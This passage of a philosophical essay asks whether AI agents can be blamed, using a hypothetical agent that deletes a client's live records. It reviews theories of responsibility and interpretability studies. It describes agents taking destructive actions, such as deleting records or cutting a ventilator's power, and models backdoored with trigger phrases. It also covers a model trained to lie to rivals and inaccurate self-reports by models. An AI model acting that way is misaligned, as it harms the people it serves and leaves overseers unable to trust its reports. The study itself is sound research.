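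None of the judges looked for knowledge in the software. The majority could look to Boonen's knowledge because the software was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what he had programmed it to do. The trial judge, whom Mance quotes, expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the question for systems that can give different outputs for the same input and that act without human involvement.

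The important difference may be whether a person chose the specific action, rather than whether the program is deterministic. Developers can make a language model far more predictable on repeated inputs by setting it to always choose the most likely next word, but they still wouldn't have decided what it should do with the client's folder. Boonen chose the number 10, and a court could ask him why. Because nobody chose the office agent's delete command in that way, its developers' knowledge is a poor substitute for its own.

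### Crimes that need a guilty mind

The legal view works well for compensation, which needn't depend on what the agent believed. It can also act as a deterrent, since a firm that has to pay for its agents' mistakes has a reason to supervise them. But the firm will still want to know what went wrong before it spends money on a fix. If an agent confused two labels, clearer labels might prevent the mistake from happening again, but they would do little if the agent understood the labels and didn't care.

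Gervais and Nay call criminal law the hardest area of law to apply to harm by AI, and they oppose attributing guilt to machines. They would look instead at the people who deployed the system, who may have been reckless if they released it knowing it was dangerous. They also suggest offences of creating an unjustifiable risk, which wouldn't require proof that anyone intended the particular harm. If an outsider planted an instruction in order to destroy the records, prosecutors can rely on his intention and treat the agent as his instrument.

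The difficulty arises when no human intended the harm. Suppose a hospital's AI agent cuts the power to a patient's ventilator to save electricity, and the patient dies. A manager who knew that the agent might do something like this could be guilty of manslaughter. If a nurse had cut the power knowing that the patient would die, we would call it murder. Gervais and Nay's approach lets a court convict the manager for what he did, but it doesn't establish whether the agent knew what it was doing. Ayres and Balkin's argument about liberty doesn't resolve this either, because protecting liberty is only one reason for criminal courts to consider what people actually knew. It would also be unfair to condemn someone as a murderer for an innocent mistake, and it would be similarly unfair to blame the agent for one, if it could be blamed at all.

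## The view that neither behaviour nor internal representation is enough

A two-year-old who pours juice into a laptop may know exactly where the juice is going and want it to go there, but her parents still shouldn't blame her. Some philosophers think AI systems are in the same position. On their view, even if the bookkeeping firm could prove, by any interpretivist or representationalist standard, that its agent knew the records were live, only people could be to blame.

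Interpretivists can accept this, as Dennett did when he asked whether HAL was to blame. Strasser and Wilby point out in *The AI-Stance* that he recommended a further stance, the "personal stance", for treating something as an ethical being. It is harder to say what the toddler lacks and whether an AI could have it.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks that algorithms lack sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She borrows the idea of a zombie from the philosophy of mind, a physical duplicate of a human being that behaves exactly as we do but feels nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends without feeling sympathy or guilt. Suppose you ask one to get off your foot because it is hurting you, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain.

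Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is like. Something that feels nothing can't value anything, and its "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. Without values it can't act for moral reasons, so it can't be morally responsible. Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She also doesn't think sentience is sufficient. Psychopaths can feel pain and can report what other people think is wrong, but they feel no remorse, and she doubts that they are full moral agents. An office agent that can explain at length why nobody should delete a client's records may not be one either.

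Véliz rejects the view that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. She argues that a program can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a program designed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2021, because nobody writes out a language model's behaviour as a list of such rules, and current models handle the vaccination case correctly. She also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. Users now often get models to drop a plan by giving reasons against it, though Véliz could reply that the models treat those reasons as further instructions.

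Her more important worry is that blaming algorithms would excuse their designers. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it doesn't show that an AI can't be blameworthy. One party's blame doesn't have to reduce another's, since two clerks who plan a theft together can each be fully to blame.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could be a moral agent without any subjective experience. She points out that none of the most popular theories of belief requires experience. For example, a person who believes that Switzerland is a country takes her passport when she travels to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. The same goes for many desires and intentions. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information is available to it for reasoning and memory, but a being without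 subjective experience could have that too. She makes similar arguments about having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. She doesn't claim that existing AI systems can do all this.

They disagree mostly about moral understanding, and Véliz is more convincing about some wrongs than others. It is hard to see how something that had never felt anything could fully understand why torture is wrong. But the office agent destroyed property that a client had entrusted to the firm, and it might understand trust and property without ever having been hurt. Véliz could answer that losing property matters only because of how it affects people who can feel.

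If sentience is required, more behavioural evidence won't help, because a moral zombie would behave just as we do while feeling nothing. Current interpretability methods can't establish sentience either. Researchers might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever a model processes text about pain, but they would expect the same pattern in a model that represented pain without feeling it. To tell the two apart, they would first need a well-supported theory of which systems feel, and Véliz suspects that feeling may require a living body. If philosophical zombies, which are physically identical to us but feel nothing, are possible, even a complete physical description of a system wouldn't show whether it feels. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an algorithm is sentient, so on her view nobody is currently justified in blaming an AI for anything.

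### Freedom and knowledge of right and wrong

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma starts from two capacities that resemble the control and knowledge conditions on blame. The first is the capacity to choose freely, which requires at least that the agent directly causes its own actions. The second is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into having moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

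The firm could test most of the second capacity by giving the agent cases to judge. It would also want to know whether these judgments influence what the agent does when nobody has mentioned ethics. Brey (2014) holds that moral considerations must guide a moral agent's intentions and actions. Interpretability could help by showing whether the agent's computation used any information about the client's interests before the agent issued the command.

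But Himma thinks it is reasonable to suppose that both capacities require consciousness. He also thinks praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. An AI could therefore pass every test of moral knowledge and still fail to qualify, for the same reason as Véliz's zombies. The point about shame is more persuasive for punishment than for blame, because people blame dead tyrants, who can no longer feel ashamed. Himma could reply that the tyrants could have felt ashamed when they were alive.

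Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2006 that even if some of a computer's states counted as mental states, the computer would still lack intentions that arise from its own freedom. She thought computers are part of the moral world because their designers and users build intentions into them, but that this doesn't make them moral agents.

It is hard to say what evidence could show that an AI meets this condition. Interpretability research explains a model's outputs by tracing their causes. If freedom means that nothing outside the agent fully determined its choice, this research could at most rule freedom out by finding causes that did. Random variation in the outputs wouldn't establish freedom either, since a coin toss isn't a free choice. If a free choice can have causes, whether a choice is free depends on the kind of causes it has, which researchers can investigate.

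### Who can be on the receiving end of blame

Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, approached responsibility through what he called reactive attitudes, the attitudes people take towards each other, such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) describes them as responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If the office agent knew the records were live and simply wanted the space, we would naturally accuse it of indifference. But nobody resents a falling roof tile for being indifferent to the person below, and indifference seems insulting only when it comes from something that could have cared.

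Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that might be made in someone's defence. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" are about the injury. They are reasons to think that this particular act didn't show ill will, but we can still resent the same person for a later one. "He's only a child" is about the person, and is a reason not to resent him at all. Philosophers now usually call the first kind excuses and the second exemptions. Mixing up two folders would be an agent's excuse for deleting the wrong one. The claim that no AI is the sort of thing one can blame would be an exemption, and it would apply even if the agent had known exactly what it was deleting.

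When people exempt someone from responsibility, they tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see him as somebody to manage, treat, cure or train. Strawson wrote that you can talk to such a person and even negotiate with him, but "you cannot reason with him". Engineers mostly take this attitude to their models already.

Later philosophers developed the idea that blame is addressed to someone. Gary Watson described the reactive attitudes as early forms of communication, which make sense only if the other party can understand the message. Michael McKenna compared blaming someone to taking a turn in a conversation. The wrongdoer's act shows how he regards the victim, the victim replies by blaming him, and the wrongdoer can then apologise, explain himself or argue back.

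Strawson thought that asking for forgiveness involves both admitting a fault and repudiating the attitude behind it for the future, or at least the near future. Language models look like good candidates because they can reply to messages, and PocketOS's coding agent even confessed to guessing. But if that confession left no trace in the agent's memory files or its training, the next session will be as likely to guess as the last one, and the confession means as little as an apology that a person soon forgets.

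For better evidence than an apology, the firm could tell the agent why deleting the invoices was wrong, and later give it a job involving payroll files, which the complaint didn't mention. If the agent took more care because it had understood the complaint, this would be some evidence that it can respond to blame. Interpretability might help show whether the complaint influenced the later decision. But no finding about the agent's activations at the time of the deletion could show how it would respond to criticism afterwards.

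Even a good result would leave it unclear whether the firm had persuaded the agent or merely adjusted it. "Please check with me first, because clients rely on these files" gives a human clerk a reason, but for a system that runs on text it is also a change of settings.

### Morality without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, accept that artificial systems can be moral agents, and deny that this requires mental states, free will or responsibility. They look for three features:

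- **Interactivity:** the system responds to its surroundings by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without an outside stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system has these features depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable properties used to describe it. For example, a model with fixed weights may not look adaptable if we describe only the weights, but it does if we include a notes file in which it records new rules for itself.

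Morality then becomes a threshold on what we can observe. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The firm might set the threshold at no deletions of live client folders. If its agent deleted one, it would count as evil whether it knew what it was deleting, mixed up the folders or received a garbled listing. Floridi and Sanders don't offer this as a theory of blame, and it would be absurd as one. In passages that Véliz quotes, they say that an agent is morally accountable for good or evil if it is the source of it, and that to be responsible it must also "show the right intentional states". So accountability here means little more than being the source, and a log of the agent's commands is enough to establish it.

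Véliz objects that it makes no sense to identify something as a moral agent without also evaluating it as responsible, because being a moral agent means being responsible for one's moral actions. The dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means, since neither side would blame the office agent merely for deleting the records. Floridi and Sanders's broader use of the term lets engineers rate and restrict harmful programs without first settling whether they have minds, but it also makes a safety rating easy to mistake for a moral judgment.

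### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's account of control gives investigators more to examine. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) describes a driver who steers his car to the right, unaware that the steering is broken and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but he still guided it, which he wouldn't have done if a seizure had made him jerk the wheel. Fischer calls this guidance control and thinks it is all the control that responsibility requires.

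Véliz says that people don't feel moral outrage at algorithms partly because an algorithm, given its design and input, couldn't have acted otherwise. If Fischer is right, this common defence of machines fails, because being unable to act otherwise doesn't by itself excuse anyone. On his account, responsibility depends on how the act actually came about.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the details of the account. Combined with what Fischer says about ownership, it gives an investigator five steps:

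1. Identify the mechanism that produced the act. Fischer means the way the act came about, for example through ordinary practical reasoning or through someone electrically stimulating the agent's brain.
2. Keep that mechanism fixed, and consider other situations in which there would have been sufficient reason to act differently.
3. Ask whether the agent would recognise those reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. Someone who sees that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket, but not that $6 million is, fails this test.
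4. Ask whether there is at least one such situation in which the agent would recognise the reason and act on it.
5. Ask whether the mechanism is the agent's own. Fischer thinks people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for what they do when they act from it.

Steps 3 and 4 make up what Fischer and Ravizza call moderate responsiveness to reasons. The fourth step is easy to pass because they think that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, a claim many critics reject. An office agent that deleted a clearly labelled live folder in nine reruns out of ten would pass if it spared the folder once because of the label. The third step is harder, and an agent that protected a folder containing one month of live invoices but not one containing three months would fail it, like the concert-goer.

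Todd and Tognazzini argue that Fischer and Ravizza's test still holds some people responsible when it shouldn't. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see this about yours. If his pattern of recognising reasons counts as understandable, Fischer and Ravizza have to hold him responsible for slapping you, although he couldn't have recognised the reason not to. If it doesn't, they can't hold him responsible for slapping someone else, such as Jessica, even though he knows that her pain matters. One repair Todd and Tognazzini consider is to require that the agent could have recognised the reason that actually applied.

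This repair matters for AI agents because they can be competent in general and still miss things in odd cases. Suppose the office agent heeds every warning except those written in a client's own abbreviations, and the only warning on the folder it deleted was written that way. On the repaired account, the agent wouldn't be to blame, even though its general record of responding to reasons would be excellent.

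### Finding out which mechanism operated

The first two steps give a reason to use internal evidence whether or not representationalism is true. Reruns show how a mechanism responds to reasons only if that same mechanism operates in each rerun.

Suppose the office agent can arrive at a delete command in two ways. It can work out what a folder contains and what would be lost, or it can complete the command just from the look of the file listing. It deleted the records in the second way. When the firm reruns the task with the folder labelled "LIVE – DO NOT DELETE", the capital letters are enough to trigger the more careful process, and the agent leaves the folder alone. The firm concludes that its agent responds well to reasons, but the rerun tested a different process from the one that deleted the records, and that earlier process may not respond to reasons at all.

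More reruns might expose the difference, but any change large enough to test the agent's response to reasons may also change the process. Researchers could instead look inside the agent and block the computation that carries information about the folder's contents to the command. If the block made no difference in a replay of the original run, but made the agent delete the clearly labelled folder too, the two runs probably relied on different processes.

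None of this requires finding a state that means "these records are live". A doctor who detects a seizure on a recording of a driver's brain activity learns what turned the wheel without learning anything about how brains store beliefs. Fischer says his account fits a wide range of views about the mind, so an interpretivist who accepted it would have as much reason as anyone else to examine the agent's computations.

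The account is less clear about what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer assumes that we have intuitions about clear cases, such as the difference between ordinary reasoning and a neurosurgeon's interference. If we call a language model's whole network one mechanism, almost any competent agent would pass the test, and looking inside would add little. If the mechanism is instead the exact pattern of activations, changing a single word of the input would produce a different mechanism, and we would learn nothing from the reruns. A sensible answer lies between these. Interpretability researchers can describe the differences between two runs, but they can't discover from the activations alone which differences matter for blame.

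Ownership also requires certain attitudes. On Fischer's account, taking responsibility means having certain beliefs about oneself as an agent whose choices affect the world, and saying the right words isn't enough. Whether the office agent has such beliefs is the kind of question interpretivists and representationalists disagree about. Fischer says he could give up this part of his account, but he would then need another way to explain why someone acting under secret mind control isn't responsible, even if the implanted mechanism responds well to reasons.

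## Whether two systems can act alike and differ in responsibility

Suppose two bookkeeping firms use AI agents that behave exactly alike but work in completely different ways internally. Each agent deleted a client's live records and said afterwards that it had mistaken them for a test copy. The two agents would do and say the same things in every possible situation, including every rerun and every question anyone could ask. Could one of them be to blame and the other not?

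An interpretivist who goes by behaviour alone has to say that the two agents have the same beliefs and intentions. If one of them made an honest mistake, so did the other. A representationalist can say that only one of them had the mistaken belief, because nothing inside the other carried it. (Someone who thinks blame requires feeling has a separate reason to distinguish them, since one might be a moral zombie, but that isn't a difference in what they believed.)

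Nobody could ever check that two agents match in every possible situation, so philosophers argue about this question using imaginary machines.

### Blockhead

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first list every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it does the same with conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. In a version that needs less storage, the programmers store a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the person might say.

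Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. It could talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha about anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that the same design would work for a robot, because its senses could be limited to a finite number of different inputs. An office agent built this way would have a stored command for every sequence of file listings, messages and errors that could reach it in, say, a month. It could do everything an ordinary agent would do in that month without working out what a folder contained.

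Block was writing about intelligence, meaning something like having thought or reason, but his argument extends easily to blame. If the table agent has no thoughts, it neither knew that the records were live nor mistook them for anything else. Blame requires a belief or something very like one, so the table agent can't be to blame. If an ordinary agent that behaves the same way could be to blame, then two systems can act alike and differ in responsibility.

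I find it hard to accept that Blockhead has beliefs, though an interpretivist could insist that it does, since attributing beliefs predicts its replies as well as it predicts Aunt Bertha's. If Aunt Bertha stopped believing that her sister lives in Leeds, she would change her answers to hundreds of questions and post her letters somewhere else. But if the programmers changed one of Blockhead's entries about Leeds, every other entry would stay the same.

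### Could such a machine exist?

The table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup>. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of these sensible sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. The tree is smaller because it branches only when the person speaks, but fifty such turns would still give it 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

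A table for the office agent would also grow too large to build. If only 1,000 different things could appear on its screen at each step, the table would need a million branches after two steps, 10<sup>30</sup> after ten, and more than the number of atoms in the universe by the twenty-seventh.

Block replies that Blockhead only has to be logically possible. If a theory says that having a belief is just behaving in certain ways, then even an imaginary machine that behaves in those ways without having the belief refutes it. This seems right to me, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that anything in the real world that behaves so well has beliefs. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes two philosophers who think Alan Turing made only this weaker claim when he proposed judging machines by their conversation.

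The weaker claim is enough for the bookkeeping firm, which doesn't have to worry that its agent is a complete lookup table. It might still worry that the agent has memorised many answers and works out very little. Some evidence counts against this for language models in general. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left every game that began with one of the four out of the training data. The model played those games just as well as the others, which it couldn't have done by looking them up.

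### Whose intelligence is it?

Block's own objection to Blockhead is that its intelligence belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun and stored it as the reply to that exact conversation. Block compares Blockhead to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are not evidence that he is good at chess.

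This explanation fits our judgments about blame. If a programmer had stored the command "delete the live records" as the response to exactly the listing that the office agent saw, we would probably blame the programmer. But Block thinks that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence rather than its makers', just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it. Language models are closer to the child in this respect, since nobody wrote out their responses one by one.

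An interpretivist could therefore say that the beliefs we find in Blockhead's behaviour are real but belong to the programmers. But this makes attitudes depend on the behaviour's origin as well as on the behaviour itself. Block also points out that the stored conversations could in principle have arisen by chance, in which case there would be no programmers to hold the beliefs.

McDermott thinks Block is too quick to dismiss the machine. Suppose someone wrote a program that worked the way a human mind does, and another program converted it into a table by computing all its replies in advance. Programmers often speed up software by storing results this way. The table would be an optimised version of the original, and McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original should grant them to the table too.

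He makes it less obvious that Blockhead is mindless, but I doubt he helps anyone who wants to blame it. All the weighing of reasons took place while the conversion program was running. Looking up the result later seems more like carrying out instructions in a dead man's letter, where we might blame the man for what he wrote but it would be odd to blame the letter.

### A modest condition on the inside

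The simplest response for an interpretivist is to add a condition that the behaviour must not come from a giant lookup table. Block considers a version of this condition, which requires an intelligent system to produce its sensible replies without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. He says that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded his point, since the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

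Block also thinks the condition is ad hoc, because other strange machines would satisfy it, such as one that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot behave exactly as you would. He thinks this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, although he admits that the case needs more discussion. I am less sure about this machine than about the table, because tracking every particle in your brain would also mean tracking whatever your beliefs consist in.

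The concession is small in any case, because the condition rules out only one kind of inner working and doesn't require a state that means "this is the test copy". Block doesn't require one either. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work on quite different engineering principles, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So Blockhead gives representationalists only limited help. If neither office agent is a table, Block's argument doesn't show that one could be to blame and the other not.

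### The man who would have done it anyway

Frankfurt's (1969) *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* gives better support for examining a system's internal states, although it wasn't about minds and machines. Many philosophers had assumed that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise, and Frankfurt argued against this.

Harry Frankfurt imagines a man called Black who wants Jones to do something, and who can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will make him do it, by a threat, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided doing it, yet he seems just as much to blame as if Black had never existed, because Black played no part in what happened. If Black had stepped in, Jones would have done the same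 thing but wouldn't have been to blame for it.

Frankfurt concludes that an inability to do otherwise excuses people only if they acted solely because of it. Some critics reply that Black needs an early sign of what Jones is going to decide, such as a moment of hesitation, and that Jones could at least have given a different sign. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this reply the flicker of freedom. Other critics object that the cases are too bizarre to tell us about ordinary blame, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020). According to the entry, however, some cases are ordinary, such as a learner who steers right while her instructor is ready to turn the car right if she doesn't.

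Interpretivists can appeal to the flicker. If Jones would have hesitated in one case and not in the other, the two cases differ in behaviour, so they don't show that blame can vary while behaviour stays the same. But a firm that wants to know whether its agent was to blame could easily miss such a flicker.

Suppose a saboteur has installed a program between the office agent and the server. If the agent issues the command that deletes the live records, the program does nothing. If the agent issues any other command, the program replaces it with the deletion command. The firm reruns the task with the folder clearly labelled as live, and the records disappear again. Someone who didn't know about the program would conclude that the agent ignores labels, even though it may have tried to spare the folder every time.

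After finding the program, the firm can remove it and rerun the agent to see what it does on its own. If the agent does the same thing every time, the firm can tell whether the agent or the saboteur's program deleted the records. But if the agent deletes the folder in five runs out of ten, the firm still won't know, and more reruns won't help. It needs evidence of what happened that day, such as a log of the command as it left the model.

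Two incidents can look identical from outside, and produce the same results in every rerun, even though only one of them was the agent's doing. An interpretivist has no reason to deny this, because the log shows who acted, not what anyone believed. Frankfurt's argument, like Fischer and Ravizza's account, gives everyone a reason to investigate what actually caused an act.

### Agents that match on every test so far

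In practice, investigators face two agents that have behaved alike on, say, fifty tests but would behave differently on a fifty-first that nobody has run. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss models that earlier researchers deliberately trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appeared. A tester who never used the phrase would see no misbehaviour.

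Such models prove only that observed behaviour isn't enough, though people sometimes cite them as proof that behaviour in general isn't. The two agents would act differently if they met the phrase, so an interpretivist can say that they have different attitudes. An interpretivist will also want to find the difference before it does any damage, and looking inside may be the quickest way to do so.

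Two systems can get the same score on a test while using different methods, and examining their computations can reveal the difference. Goldstein and Levinstein report an example from a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network began by memorising its training data, so it got those sums right but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it switched to a general method that represents numbers as positions on a circle, and began to get new sums right too. Anyone who tested it only on the training sums would have seen a perfect score before and after the switch. Researchers who examined its computations could see which method it was using, and so could predict how it would do on sums that nobody had tried. If that prediction had failed, an interpretivist would have judged the network by its answers rather than by what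 the researchers had found inside it.

Finding a hidden trigger in a model may not show whether the model is trying to deceive anybody or has something more like a reflex. Smith and colleagues, who raise this question, compare the model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by making small changes to the prompt and watching how its behaviour changes.

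### "It was playing a part"

Language models readily take on characters, and a model can do real harm while in character. Suppose the office agent's instructions were "You are Max, a ruthless efficiency expert who never asks permission", and it then deleted the client's records. Its developer might say that the agent was only playing a part.

With human actors, that excuse depends on what the actor believed. An actor who shoots a colleague with a gun that he reasonably believes to be loaded with blanks has made a terrible mistake. If he knows that the bullets are real and fires because the script tells him to, he is a murderer. So "it was playing a part" could mean that the agent took the server for a prop, or that it knew the records were real and pursued Max's aims anyway. Only the first is much of an excuse. (Developers also train most models to present themselves as a helpful, honest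 assistant. If acting in character were an excuse by itself, and the assistant is a character too, the excuse would cover nearly everything a model does.)

Smith and colleagues looked for signs of which prompts models take seriously. In one scenario from MASK, a set of tests for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its posture as "ramrod straight" and mentioned the adrenaline in its veins. Smith and colleagues think it was treating the prompt as an exercise in writing fiction. When they asked it what job the writer of such a prompt was likely to have, it very often guessed AI researcher or engineer. When they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost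 always answered as Gemini again.

Smith and colleagues got a very different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and changed its answer only when given strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's training). Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply following instructions. Smith and colleagues suggest that the plain instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. If they are right, its claim to be Qwen was closer to an honest error than to a lie or a performance.

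All of this evidence is behavioural, and it fits the interpretivist's view that playing a part is a pattern of dispositions. Someone playing a part drops it when asked, and acts differently once convinced that the gun is loaded. The firm could test its agent the same way, by keeping the instruction to be Max and adding convincing evidence that a real client needs the records. If the agent then leaves the records alone, it had probably taken the scene for fiction, but if it deletes them anyway, the role doesn't excuse it.

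Smith and colleagues raise a difficulty that such tests can't fully answer. A model may drop a role as soon as someone mentions role-playing, but the mention itself may have prompted it to consider whether the scene was real, so this doesn't show that the model regarded the scene as fiction while it was acting. A representationalist will say there is a further fact about whether anything in the model represented the scene as fictional when it issued the command. An interpretivist can reply that regarding the scene as fiction is nothing more than being this easily brought to see it as fiction. I think the representationalist has the better argument, at least about blame, because an actor who would have realised the gun was loaded if anyone had mentioned it still didn't know it was loaded when he fired.

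### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

The firm could also ask the agent whether it had thought the server was real, but a 2025 result shows why the answer might be unreliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95.

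When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one. They suggest that it learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to learn for itself how to do them. Nothing they found suggests that the model had an accurate account of its own method to conceal, so there is no sign that it was lying.

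A child who really carried the 1 would give the same answer and the same explanation. The difference between them doesn't matter for blame, because nobody is to blame for an unusual way of adding. Such a difference would matter if the office agent deleted the folder without checking its label and then said it had checked.

An agent's reports of what it believed may still be more accurate than its reports of how it computed something, so a bad explanation of one sum isn't reason enough to dismiss all of a model's reports about itself. People are bad at describing how they do mental arithmetic, but they can tell you which folder they meant to delete. The firm would have to check the agent's reports against what it did and, if possible, against what happened inside it.

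## How far interpretability can identify beliefs and intentions

If the bookkeeping firm can't trust its agent's account of the deletion, it could hire researchers to apply a probe to the agent's activations from just before the command. A reading of "live" might not be enough to show that the agent believed the records were live.

This conclusion could be wrong in three ways. The agent's activations may have contained the information without the agent using it. The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with live folders. Or the probe may work in the runs it was trained on but fail in the run where the records were lost.

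### From a probe reading to a belief

Goldstein and Levinstein describe how researchers trained probes on the activations of the Othello model mentioned earlier, which had been trained only on lists of moves. The probes classified each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. This seems to be strong evidence that the model keeps track of the board, unless the probes were computing the position themselves. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training, recover the list of moves from the activations, and calculate the position from them, in which case the probe would be representing the board rather than the model.

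Researchers usually keep their probes very simple, which makes this less likely. They can also edit the activations so that a black square reads as white, and see whether the model chooses moves that suit the altered board. If it does, the model was probably using the information.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists three criteria for saying that an internal state represents something in a given task. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information to do the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. A successful probe shows only that the first criterion is met.

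In the office agent's case, the firm may learn little even from this. If the file listing included the word "live", the activations probably carried some trace of that word for a while, and a probe could detect it. But the firm could have learned as much by reading the listing. A probe would be more informative if the agent had to work out that the folder was live, for example from the dates on the invoices.

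### Probes that detect the wrong thing

Researchers usually score probes by a measure called AUROC. For a truth probe, this is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Early truth probes often detected something other than truth. In the best-known example, Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes fail on sentences containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined a similar failure in more detail. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer of the network onwards. But between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes scored close to 0 on the negated versions, calling true statements false and false ones true. The problem disappeared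 in the middle layers. A researcher who picked an early layer and tested only sentences without "not" would therefore have seen an almost perfect score and misunderstood what the probe detected.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a more worrying case for anyone assigning blame. In a simple game, a language model reads in its instructions whether an access flag is set to 0 or 1, and then someone asks it for the value. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time.

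Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so nothing in the training data determines which of them the probe is detecting. When Jayabahu applied a probe like this to the conversations with rivals, its average score was 0.006. A researcher might have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was there all along. (The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. And because the instructions stated the value, it may have been detecting a stored copy of them.)

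The firm could easily make the same mistake. It would naturally train its probe on data from ordinary days, when the agent leaves live folders alone and deletes test copies. On those days, "this folder is live" and "this folder should be left alone" are true of the same folders. If the probe detects the second, it may classify a live folder as a test copy when the agent knowingly deletes it, and the firm would then wrongly excuse the agent. To avoid this, the firm would need training runs in which the agent deletes folders that it knows are live, perhaps because the manager has ordered it to.

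Two equally careful investigators could also reach opposite verdicts by using different probes. Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 different versions of its instructions and tested two probes on each, one trained afresh for each version and one trained once and left unchanged. On one version, both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. Checking either probe only on honest conversations would not have revealed this difference.

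### Performance on new cases

The best results in detecting deception are impressive. According to Jayabahu, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes in 2025 on the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions, and the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception they hadn't been trained on. Later work has found many ways to make such probes fail.

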